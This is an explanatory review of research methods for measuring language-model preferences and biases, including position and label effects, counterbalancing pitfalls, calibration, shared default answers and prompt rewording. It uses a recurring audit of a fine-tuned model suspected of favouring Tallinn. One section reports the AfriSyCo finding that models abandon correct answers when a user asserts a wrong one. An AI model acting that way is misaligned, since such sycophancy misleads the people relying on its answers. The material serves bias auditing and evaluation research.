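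If a model has an m of −0.2 and an s of 0.2, then on a dilemma where θ is zero, p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b is −0.46. Where θ is +0.8, the two shares are 0.95 and 0.99, so b is only −0.04. The model is equally susceptible to the format in both cases, but its strong preference in the second means the format rarely changes its answer.

For this reason, a small bias in a test can have several explanations. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning showed almost no susceptibility to the answer word, even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas. That is fairly good evidence of robustness, but the interval for m ran from −0.12 to +0.09. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggested that large pulls from the word and the position were working against each other.

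Huang tested the curve by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's results on ten new dilemmas before reading any of its yes-no answers. The average pull of the word was predicted to be −0.44 and turned out to be −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and the old average for position would have been a better forecast than the curve. The evidence that the formula describes results is stronger than the evidence that it predicts them.

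Researchers often choose close calls for behavioural probes, and these are the questions where an option's letter or the word "no" can most easily decide the result.

### How counterbalancing can hide a fixed answer

The usual precaution against such effects is to counterbalance, showing each option equally often in each position or under each label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) showed in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that counterbalancing can make a model that ignores the options look like one that weighs them evenly.

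Suppose a model must choose between Lisbon as option A and Tallinn as option B, and it answers B in all twenty draws. The tester swaps the cities, and the model answers B in all twenty new draws. Each city then has twenty answers, much the same split as a model with no preference would produce. Claude Opus 4.8 answered one of the researchers' dilemmas in exactly this way. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options moved and chose the same side in 93% of its answers.

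Position lock means that a model gives the same letter whichever option is assigned to it. If A always comes first, as is usual, the lock could be due to the letter or to its place in the list. The tester would need to vary the two separately, as Huang did, to find out which.

Won and colleagues put eighteen dilemmas, such as candour against care, to nine models in Korean. They collected forty answers per model and dilemma, twenty with each arrangement of the labels. To measure how firmly a model chose, they used an extremity index:

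extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of answers that choose one designated side of a dilemma. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. The lock fraction is the share of dilemmas on which the letter the model chooses most often stays the same after the options swap labels.

GPT-5.5 had an extremity of 0.95 and no locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an extremity of 0.06, was locked on all eighteen dilemmas and answered B 95% of the time. Its extremity was lower than indifference would produce, since a model that tossed a fair coin for each answer would average about 0.13 with forty draws. Opus 4.8 had an extremity of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where its letter followed the content and 0.17 on the eleven locked ones. Taken alone, its overall score of 0.34 would look like mild preferences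 throughout.

Extremity and lock fraction had a correlation of −0.986 across the nine models, but Won and colleagues warn that much of this follows from the definitions. A locked dilemma has a P close to 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so extremity can hardly exceed one minus the lock fraction. The correlation would be strongly negative in almost any sample and is therefore not independent evidence that locks cause low scores.

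The lock fraction also needs a comparison with chance. With twenty draws per arrangement, an indifferent model has a 41.2% probability of a majority for A, the same for B, and a 17.6% probability of a tie. It therefore has a 33.9% probability (2 × 0.412²) of giving the same majority letter in both arrangements, and would seem locked on about six of the eighteen dilemmas. Chance does not readily explain Opus's eleven (p ≈ 0.017), but it could explain Claude Sonnet 5's nine (p ≈ 0.12). Won and colleagues therefore treat the lock as established for DeepSeek and Opus and as undetermined for Sonnet.

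### The same model through different software

The results changed when Won and colleagues accessed the same models in other ways. The Anthropic models had first answered through a subscription command-line program, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. The researchers then sent the questions directly to the provider's programming interface (API), and later repeated them there with reasoning enabled.

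| Model | Measure | Original client | Direct API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | no reading | 0.63 |
| | Lock fraction | 1.00 | no reading | 0.22 |

DeepSeek has no middle reading because it returned empty replies without a reasoning allowance. For Opus, nearly all the rise in extremity came from the change of client, with reasoning off in both cases. Enabling reasoning lowered the lock fraction further, below what an indifferent model would produce by chance. Won and colleagues argue that the low readings in the first column cannot count as evidence of neutrality. They do not claim that the last column shows the models' true values.

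The models did not always reason when reasoning was turned on. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned on only 17.6% of the prompts, perhaps because the answer was just one letter. Similarly, Huang found that Sonnet 4.6 at low effort used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. Testers should therefore record how much a model reasoned as well as its reasoning setting.

When models did reason, format effects often shrank but did not all disappear. In Huang's data, reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect, but the effect of the answer word remained. In Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, but the ordinary flip pair barely changed and so did not show the improvement.

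The software that reads the answers can also create a lock. Won and colleagues first used a program that accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its forty replies, often in sentences that mentioned both letters. The program recorded these replies as choices, which made Haiku seem locked. When only replies beginning with A or B were accepted, that lock disappeared and a different dilemma became Haiku's only locked one.

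### When order overrides a preference

Counterbalancing can also hide a model's preference between the options themselves. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied this with three models that are now old (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B). The models chose between wall colours for a child's room and, in a separate test, between job candidates. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and compared the choices at temperatures 0 and 1.

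They classify the results in three ways:

- A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature zero and favours it at temperature 1.
- A preference is fragile if the order decides the answer at temperature zero, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if the order decides the answer at temperature zero and the options split evenly at temperature 1.

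Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with invented scores. Option a is worth 5 to the model and option b is worth 5.1, but the option listed first gains 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option is listed first wins (5.2 to 5.1 for a, 5.3 to 5 for b), so the average over both orders is an even split, although the model values b more. At temperature 1, suppose random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 is added to the score of the first option. When listed first, a wins 62.5% of the time and b wins 87.5%. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the choices, which reveals the preference.

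With the colours, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature zero, in all twelve combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations showed a significant preference for one colour, which the even split at temperature zero had hidden. The twelve cases cannot be used to estimate how common this is, because the researchers chose pairs in which neither colour won consistently.

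The direction of the order effect depended on the quality of the options. The models tended to choose the first colour when both suited a child's room and the second when both were poor choices. The same pattern appeared with the job candidates, but models differed in the point at which the effect reversed. With three options, GPT-4o-mini sometimes favoured the middle one, and at temperature zero it chose the middle one every time for one group of colours.

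A tester therefore can't measure position bias on one pair and subtract it from the results for another. A model that favours the second of two unattractive cities may favour the first of two attractive ones. Yin and colleagues also point out that randomising the order for each decision only randomises which option gains the advantage. This prevents a consistent advantage over many decisions, but the model can still choose the worse option in any one of them.

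One remedy for order effects is to collect many answers at a higher temperature, half in each order. This works if the order effect is weak enough that the model sometimes chooses the other option. If a model answers B every time in both orders, even at temperature 1, the tester learns nothing about what it prefers. Testers also cannot use this remedy on models whose temperature they cannot set.

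### What forced choice is good for

Forced choice remains popular because it makes answers easy to compare. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. The researchers knew that position and label could affect the models' answers, but they kept the original format for the main analysis because changing it would have made the comparison with people less direct. Yin and colleagues mention another argument for forced choice, that models judge more consistently when they compare two options than when they score each one separately.

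Forced choice can also reveal a preference that a cautious reply would hide. A model asked an open question about Lisbon and Tallinn might list the merits of both cities without choosing one, even though it would recommend Tallinn nearly every time if a user pressed it. In the study of moral reasoning, the models sometimes objected that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then sent a standard request to choose one of the options.

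However, pressing a model to choose may partly determine what it chooses. Won and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 10.3% of direct API calls. When they added instructions of the kind used for software agents, the refusals stopped, but the share of answers for a given side also moved by 17 percentage points on average.

Some conclusions still hold when a model is locked on part of a test. If two models choose opposite sides of a dilemma by a clear margin in counterbalanced prompts, a lock is an unlikely explanation, because a locked model would choose each side about 50% of the time. Won and colleagues found many such disagreements between Grok-3 and other companies' models. These disagreements made up 73% to 88% of Grok-3's measured distance from five of those models, though the percentages are uncertain because there were only eighteen dilemmas. They recommend publishing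 the lock fraction beside every extremity score, with its chance level.

Rating scales are another option, and they let a model express indifference, although Huang's results show that the phrasing of a scale affects the ratings. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models drew stronger conclusions about competence from faces than people did. The effect appeared in a choice between two options and again on nine-point scales, so the two-option format alone did not explain it.

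Huang removed the answer codes but still told the model that it had to decide. The prompt asked for one course of action in the model's own words, without "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model recorded the course chosen in each reply. Two judges from different model families found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and when both found one, they always agreed on its direction. The decisions also agreed well with the separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations.

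The judges were less reliable at deciding whether a reply contained a choice. In 120 mostly difficult cases, Huang agreed with the two judges on this 88% and 78% of the time. A tester who uses this method should therefore keep "no clear choice" as a possible result. The tester would also still have to swap the cities in the question, because free-text answers don't remove any effect of their order.

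## Preferences that comparable models share

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how strong an ordinary preference can be. Researchers asked one model 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also had a favourite each: 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Without that comparison, a tester might suspect that something in the first model's training had planted its number.

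Base-rate preferences come in two kinds. One is a tendency to give a particular answer token, such as the letter A or the word "No", whatever the question. The other is a content default, such as a frequently chosen number, animal or name, which many models learn from similar training text. Either can look like a hidden bias when a tester examines only one model, and swapping the answer labels does not remove a content default.

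### Early corrections for answer tokens

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied how GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, favours some answer tokens over others. One task was to sort texts into fourteen equally common classes. GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" and tended to choose classes whose names are common in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.67).

To measure the pull, they replaced the text with a content-free input, such as "N/A". In a prompt for rating film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was just "N/A". They then divided each answer's probability by its content-free probability and chose the answer with the highest result:

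score(i) = p(i | question) / p(i | content-free input)

If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, "Positive" scores 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and "Negative" scores 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

An input like "N/A" is not always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of classifying whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they match, so the model is biased towards answering that one follows from the other.

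For the Lisbon question, a tester could ask which city is better for "N/A". If the model still answers Tallinn nine times in ten, its leaning probably has little to do with companies. But dividing the original result by this rate would be a mistake in an audit. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to favour Tallinn on every subject, and the correction would then erase the bias the tester is looking for. It is safer to ask both the fine-tuned model and the reference model the content-free question and compare the results.

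*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) identified a related problem, surface-form competition, in which probability is divided among different ways of expressing one idea. One example asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle" as the options. A model that scores each option by its probability may give most of the probability to "bathtub", which is not an option, and leave little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase for much the same thing.

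Their remedy compares each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | neutral phrase)

Dividing an answer's probability by its base rate can remove useful information as well as bias. Suppose the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and that of "cup" from one in two thousand to one in a thousand. "Cup" is still ten times as probable, but it scores 2 and "whirlpool bath" scores 100. With the largest GPT-3 model, the method raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

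### The pull of a letter

A tester can avoid competition between phrasings by listing the options and asking for a letter, but models also have base-rate preferences among letters. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, gave five small models a prompt with no question and four options that all read "choice". They tried all 24 orders of the labels, and every model strongly favoured A wherever it appeared in the list.

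On the MMLU knowledge test, GPT-2 was right almost every time the correct answer was A and almost never otherwise. In GPT-2, Mistral and SOLAR, accuracy for each letter closely followed that letter's base rate. The two Llama models showed no significant link between the two.

Moore and colleagues then tried counterfactual prompting. The usual method compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The counterfactual method writes each letter into the prompt, as in "answer choice A is the", and compares the probability that the next word is "best", so every option is scored on the same word. This weakened the link between base rates and accuracy in every model except Llama 3, but did not remove it in all of them, apparently because a letter inside the prompt has an effect of its own.

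Nvr-X-MMLU is a control made up of four versions of the MMLU test. In the first version the correct answer is never labelled A, in the second never B, and so on. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four versions. A model that always answers A would get about 25% on an ordinary four-option test but zero on this one.

| Model | MMLU, usual method | Nvr-X, usual method | MMLU, counterfactual | Nvr-X, counterfactual |
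|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 23.1% | 0.7% | 24.8% | 13.4% |
| Llama 2 | 34.8% | 31.4% | 26.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3 | 57.4% | 56.0% | 34.1% | 31.4% |
| Mistral | 39.3% | 27.3% | 33.8% | 10.7% |
| SOLAR | 56.4% | 50.3% | 36.6% | 11.3% |

Counterfactual prompting also made most of the models much less accurate, and only Llama 3 stayed above chance on the control. The experiments tested only models of up to about ten billion parameters and used prompts without worked examples, so the preference may be weaker in larger models.

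A tester can adapt the control to preference questions, which have no correct answer. If the model tends to answer A, the tester can make sure that Tallinn is never option A. If the model still chooses Tallinn, its tendency to answer A cannot be the reason.

### Why each model needs its own correction

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the pull from real questions instead of empty ones. They take 100 questions on which each answer is correct equally often, and average the logarithm of each answer's probability. They then subtract that average from the answer's score on new questions:

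corrected score(i) = log p(i | question) − average of log p(i) over the 100 questions

One study tested twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They were two sizes each of Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1, each in a base version, which has only been through pretraining, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. All twelve leaned moderately towards "No" on yes-no questions.

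The correction helped most where the bias was large. On a reading test, the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3.1 base model rose from 59.0% to 87.9%, while the instruction-tuned version gained only 2.1 points, from 86.6%. On four groups of MMLU subjects, both versions' accuracy changed by less than one point, and in three of the eight combinations of version and subject group, the answers became slightly less evenly spread across the answer letters.

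Bhatt and Ivanova also applied corrections from one model to another in the same family, and from one prompt format to another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 105 of 1,008 transfers between models succeeded, and only 65 of 624 between prompt formats. A tester therefore can't correct a fine-tuned model's answers by subtracting the reference model's bias towards "No". The bias needs to be measured separately in each model, using the test's prompt format.

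The method also needs questions with known answers and access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. For the Lisbon probe, a tester could write factual questions about the two cities, such as which is further north, and make each city correct half the time. If more of the wrong answers named Tallinn than Lisbon, that would show a bias towards the name Tallinn. An even split would be weaker evidence against one, because format effects are smallest when a model has high confidence in its answer.

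### Default words and numbers

Models often favour particular answers much more strongly than a tester would guess. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The answers varied more for countries, where the most common one made up 31%.

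A tester can't predict these defaults from how common a word is. Only 14 categories had a favourite that was also the most common word in ordinary text among the models' answers. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but the models gave it only four times in 828 answers about vegetables.

The format of the question can also change the models' usual answer. When Parikh dropped the instruction to reply in one word, most favourites stayed the same, but the usual favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, probably because "Picasso" is the easier one-word answer.

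*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often wrote very similar replies even when the answers were longer, including identical passages. The strength of this evidence is disputed because it relies on a numerical measure of similarity. Parikh cites a re-analysis in which the measure also counted 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers as similar, though part of the effect remained. Checking whether single-word answers match exactly avoids this problem.

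Random numbers show how training can create a default. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that the most popular choices between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Ansari calculated the probability of each number directly from the model, so the results contain no sampling error. The distance from a uniform choice is

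TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

where P(n) is the probability of the number n and N is the size of the range. A distance of zero means that every number is equally likely.

In all fifteen pairs, the instruction-tuned model's answers were further from a uniform distribution. For numbers from 1 to 30, one Gemma model's distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966 with tuning, and the tuned version answered 17 almost every time. Across the fifteen pairs, the probability of 17 rose in ten and fell in five. A tester who compared only the two Gemma models could miss this variation and conclude that instruction tuning teaches models to say 17.

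The tuned models all tended to avoid round numbers. Excluding the ends of the range, base models chose multiples of ten about as often as expected if every number were equally likely (92% to 112% of the expected rate). Tuned models chose them at 0% to 12% of that rate. The prompts could explain part of the difference, since the base models completed a text with two examples while the tuned models answered a chat request.

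### Differences that a template creates

Many bias tests put the names of different groups into the same sentence and look for differences in a model's responses. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) found that the sentence itself may produce those differences.

They used templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", and had models label each sentence as negative, neutral or positive. For each group, they measured how often a model labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and subtracted the average rate over all groups:

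gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over groups

A positive gap would normally suggest that the model is biased against the group. On one of three sets of templates, most of the models fine-tuned for the task showed a significant positive gap for sentences with the word "White". Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar gap. The pattern was broadly the same on the other templates, and when the researchers prompted models without fine-tuning them. If they had tested only one model, they could have reported a surprising bias against white people as a peculiarity of that model.

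Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is markedness, the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from what writers assume. In American texts, "Black president" is common but "White president" is rare. A template that states whiteness explicitly therefore produces a sentence unlike most of the training text, so the model may misjudge it.

Similar gaps for the words "heterosexual" and "male", which writers also tend to leave out, give this explanation some support. But it doesn't explain the gap for African Americans, because writers usually do state that characteristic. Even when models agree, the gaps could come from the template or from a prejudice that all the models learned. A direct test would require training a model from scratch on text that names every group equally often, which the researchers have not done.

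One suggestion is to add a version without the group word, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO". Comparing the two would show the effect of the group word, but "a CEO" isn't a perfectly neutral baseline, because a model may already associate it with particular groups.

### Choosing a reference model

If the company started from an instruction-tuned model, the right reference is that model rather than the base model. Ansari's results show that instruction tuning alone can create a strong favourite, so a tester who used the base model might blame the company for a change that happened earlier. Parikh examined the intermediate stages of three openly documented training processes and found that the first fine-tuning stage, which used example replies, moved the models furthest towards the common answers.

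Where possible, a developer can also train a second reference model on similar data without the suspect material. Suppose the company's training data consist of business advice, including a few documents that promote Tallinn. Ordinary business advice could itself make the model more likely to name Tallinn. Comparing the fine-tuned model with both references would separate that effect from the effect of the promotional documents.

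Both models should receive the same questions, system prompt and settings through the same software. The tester should also check how often each model gives a valid answer. In one of Ansari's tests, only about 15% of a small model's replies consisted of just a number in the right range, so the most common number in those replies described only a small part of the model's behaviour.

A strong shared preference can also hide a real bias. Suppose fine-tuning triples the odds of Tallinn.

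| Reference model answers Tallinn | Fine-tuned model answers Tallinn | Draws needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | about 58 |
| 75% | 90% | about 100 |
| 97% | 99% | about 770 |

The numbers of draws are for a test at the 5% level with 80% power. The effect on the odds is the same in each row, but it is much harder to detect when the reference model already answers Tallinn almost every time. It helps to use pairs of cities that the reference model chooses about equally often, though these pairs also need counterbalancing.

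### When no earlier version is available

Outside testers often have access only to the finished model. They can compare it with models from other developers, though these differ in many ways besides the suspected bias. If the tested model and twenty others were ordinary members of the same population, the tested model would have a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of showing the strongest leaning towards Tallinn. Models from the same developer tend to resemble each other, so twenty models from four developers provide less evidence than twenty independent models would.

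Parikh's census offers a way to measure how unusual an answer is. It scores each answer by its surprisal, in bits, using only the answers of the other models:

surprisal = −log₂[(c + 1)/(F + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, F is the total number of their answers, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models answered "Name a tree" 832 times and said "oak" 790 times, and twenty different trees came up in all, including one that only the tested model named. "Oak" scores 0.11 bits, and the tree that only the tested model named scores 9.7 bits.

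A high score shows that an answer is unusual, but not why the model gave it. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs, while the most common fruit among the models was "apple". Nothing in the census suggests that anyone planted these preferences. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different developer, also answered "mango" in all eight runs.

When models share a favourite answer, asking for more than one answer can reveal how their other preferences differ. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) repeatedly asked models for ranked lists, varying the prompt and the temperature, to separate common defaults from rarer answers that a particular model kept giving. For example, most models might put the same city first on a list of places to start a company, while only one keeps putting Tallinn fourth.

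A tester who has no other model to compare with can still vary the subject of the question. If the model recommends Tallinn equally often for companies, holidays and retirement, it probably has a general preference for the name or the city. If it recommends Tallinn only for companies, the preference is more specific, but other models may well share it. Either way, the tester can report the preference but can't attribute it to the fine-tuning.

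### Shared preferences can still do harm

One objection to using a reference model is that researchers may excuse a harmful bias because other models share it. If every model wrongly rated applicants from one group as less competent, a comparison between any two might show no difference. The harm could be greater than if only one model were biased, because employers could not avoid it by switching models.

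A leaning that comparable models share can still do harm. Comparing a model with a reference model shows whether the leaning is specific to that model, which matters when a tester wants to know whether fine-tuning introduced it. Whether the leaning is acceptable depends on how the model behaves in use and on what a fair or accurate answer would be. If the fine-tuned model and the reference model both recommend Tallinn 90% of the time, the tester has found no evidence that fine-tuning added a bias. The company may still need to correct the model if many customers who get that recommendation would be better off in Lisbon. A report should therefore give each model's rate as well as the difference between them.

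## Experiments that reword the question

A test with hundreds of draws, swapped cities and a comparison between the fine-tuned model and its reference may still cover only one wording of the question. A rewording check asks the same question in many equivalent wordings and counts each wording, instead of each answer, as one observation.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) had already studied how models react to prompt formatting, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how such sensitivity affects claims about a model's opinions, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*.

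### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them pressed the models to pick an option, and only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt.

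The researchers first showed ten models each proposition with its four options, without telling them to choose one. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, gave a valid answer 75.8% of the time, and four of the ten models never did. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals.

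They then tried four ways of forcing an answer, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Mistral complied every time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences, and two versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the four. The wording of the instruction therefore affects which models appear in the results.

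Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on the two models that gave the most valid answers, Mistral and a version of GPT-3.5. They wrote ten versions of the prompt's opening line, such as replacing "What is your opinion" with "What is your view", and left the rest unchanged. Between two of these versions, Mistral's score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic scale and from −5.2 to −3.5 on the social scale. GPT-3.5's moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the same scales. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across the wordings, Mistral's answers included both agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's did on 23.

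These figures may make the models look somewhat less stable than they are. Each distance is between the two most extreme of ten results, and such a range tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. The researchers also used temperature zero, where a small shift in probability can completely reverse an answer. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart in all ten wordings, so the test consistently supported a rough description of their answers, but not an exact position.

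The last experiment replaced the multiple-choice options with writing tasks, such as a blog post that had to take a clear stance on a proposition, again with ten versions of the prompt. GPT-4 classified the texts and matched human labels at least 99% of the time. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, most multiple-choice wordings produced agreement while most free-text wordings produced disagreement. No proposition changed in the opposite direction, so random variation is an unlikely cause. Either the multiple-choice options made the models more likely to agree or the writing tasks made them less likely to. A tester who reworded only the multiple-choice version would have found majority agreement on all of these propositions and missed the disagreement in the free-text answers.

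### Later tests on newer models

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only how the questions were presented. The scale ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and the model answered with either a number or the full text of an option.

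All five models changed their answers significantly. To judge the size of the changes, Khan and colleagues converted ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the differences between fifteen countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. The shifts caused by presentation were often larger, so two studies using different layouts could match the same model to different countries' opinions.

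*AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) measures how easily a model gives up a correct answer. The researchers put multiple-choice questions in six African languages to seven open-weight models. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up message naming a wrong option and recorded whether the model switched to it. They had 1,415 correct first answers, all drawn from the same 100 source questions.

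In the main experiment, the follow-up was in English. It presented the wrong option either tentatively or as correct, and either asked the model to check independently or didn't. The researchers wrote each of the four combinations in three styles, which they call prompt families.

| Family | Tentative version | Assertive version | Request to check | Effect of assertion | Effect of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
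| Label | "Candidate answer: X" | "Correct answer: X" | "Verify the question independently" | +42.5 points | −13.8 points |
| Sentence | "A possible answer is X" | "The correct answer is X" | "Check the question independently" | +28.5 points | −11.5 points |
| Consider | "Consider X as the candidate answer" | "Treat X as the correct answer" | "Solve the question independently" | +20.1 points | −27.0 points |

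Averaged over the three families, assertive wording made models choose the wrong option 30.4 percentage points more often (95% interval 28.4 to 32.3). That interval accounts for the choice of questions but treats the families as fixed. When Awuni and colleagues resampled the families as well, the interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0. Even this is probably too narrow, because three families provide little information about how much others would differ. If the three were a random sample of possible wordings, the standard t-interval for their average would run from about 2 to 58 points. The experiment is good evidence that assertion makes these models switch more often, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much more.

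The three families may also differ in meaning, which could explain some of the spread in the table. "Treat X as the correct answer" is an instruction, while "Correct answer: X" resembles an answer key. "Solve" implies more work than "check", and the family with "solve" showed the largest effect of the request.

Adding the same sentence to both versions of a probe can change the difference between them. Without the request to check, models chose the wrong option 54.1% of the time after a tentative message and 74.7% after an assertive one. With the request, the figures were 26.8% and 67.0%. The request lowered both rates but nearly doubled the difference between them, from 20.5 to 40.2 points. A tester who added "think carefully" to every prompt as a precaution could change the result in the same way.

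The largest change came from a smaller test with follow-ups in Twi. Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%) after the original assertive message and in two (4.2%) after a paraphrase of it. That gap is too large to be explained by sampling noise, but it comes from one model, one language and one paraphrase, and several of the other models gave too few readable answers for a stable comparison.

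### Evidence that wording matters less

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that wording can have little effect. They asked five models to compare pairs drawn from fifteen countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting the culture is. The models saw each pair in both orders. The question came either on its own or as part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

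For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers repeated the whole experiment with reworded instructions, such as "composing" a Reddit post, with 63,000 elicitations per wording. They tested whether the model's choices had changed for each trait in each setting. Three of the 30 tests were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. When they compared one writing task with another, 22 of 60 tests were significant, against about three expected by chance. In a separate analysis of the countries' rankings, 8.9% of tests showed a shift after rewording and 35.6% after a change of task.

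On subjective traits, the setting changed the gap in Llama's rankings more than rewording the instructions did. Llama ranked countries of the Global North 2.68 places higher on average than those of the Global South when the question stood alone, but only 0.67 places higher in a video script. Rewording the instructions changed the gap by at most about a third of a place in any setting.

This is good evidence that harmless rewording does not always change a result, but the test was mild. Trhlik and colleagues tried one alternative wording on one model, and they changed only the lines that set the task. When testing individual choices, they also excluded pairs where the model's choice depended on the order of the countries. Those are probably the pairs where its preference was weakest and a new wording could most easily change its choice.

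The comparison with writing tasks still matters for audits. All five models favoured the Global North more when the question had no task attached than they did on average across settings. In a second experiment, with fifty outcomes such as saved lives and sums of money, the models kept the outcomes in a similar order across settings (an average correlation of 0.96). But the ratio between the values that a model placed on two outcomes varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. If the Lisbon question will come up while customers are drafting a business plan, the tester should ask it in that setting too, since twenty paraphrases of the bare question might all miss a difference that appears there.

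The effect of wording also depends on the kind of question. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, measured the values of ten models in two ways. One was a standard questionnaire with forty short portraits of people, in which respondents rate how far they resemble each one. The other was a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. Five language models each rewrote the prompts, and the researchers calculated how much the scores varied between versions:

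coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

The figure was 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the dilemmas. In the earlier experiments on yes-no bias, the phrasing of a rating scale also had a large effect on a model's ratings, so self-ratings may be especially fragile probes.

However, the dilemma scores are averages over many answers. Each of the ten values appears as an option 6,000 times in the full set, whereas the questionnaire has about four portraits per value. If a new wording makes a model stop choosing a value in some dilemmas and start choosing it in as many others, the average stays the same. Huang and colleagues' results therefore support claims about a model's overall profile more than about its answer to any single question, which is what a small probe usually measures.

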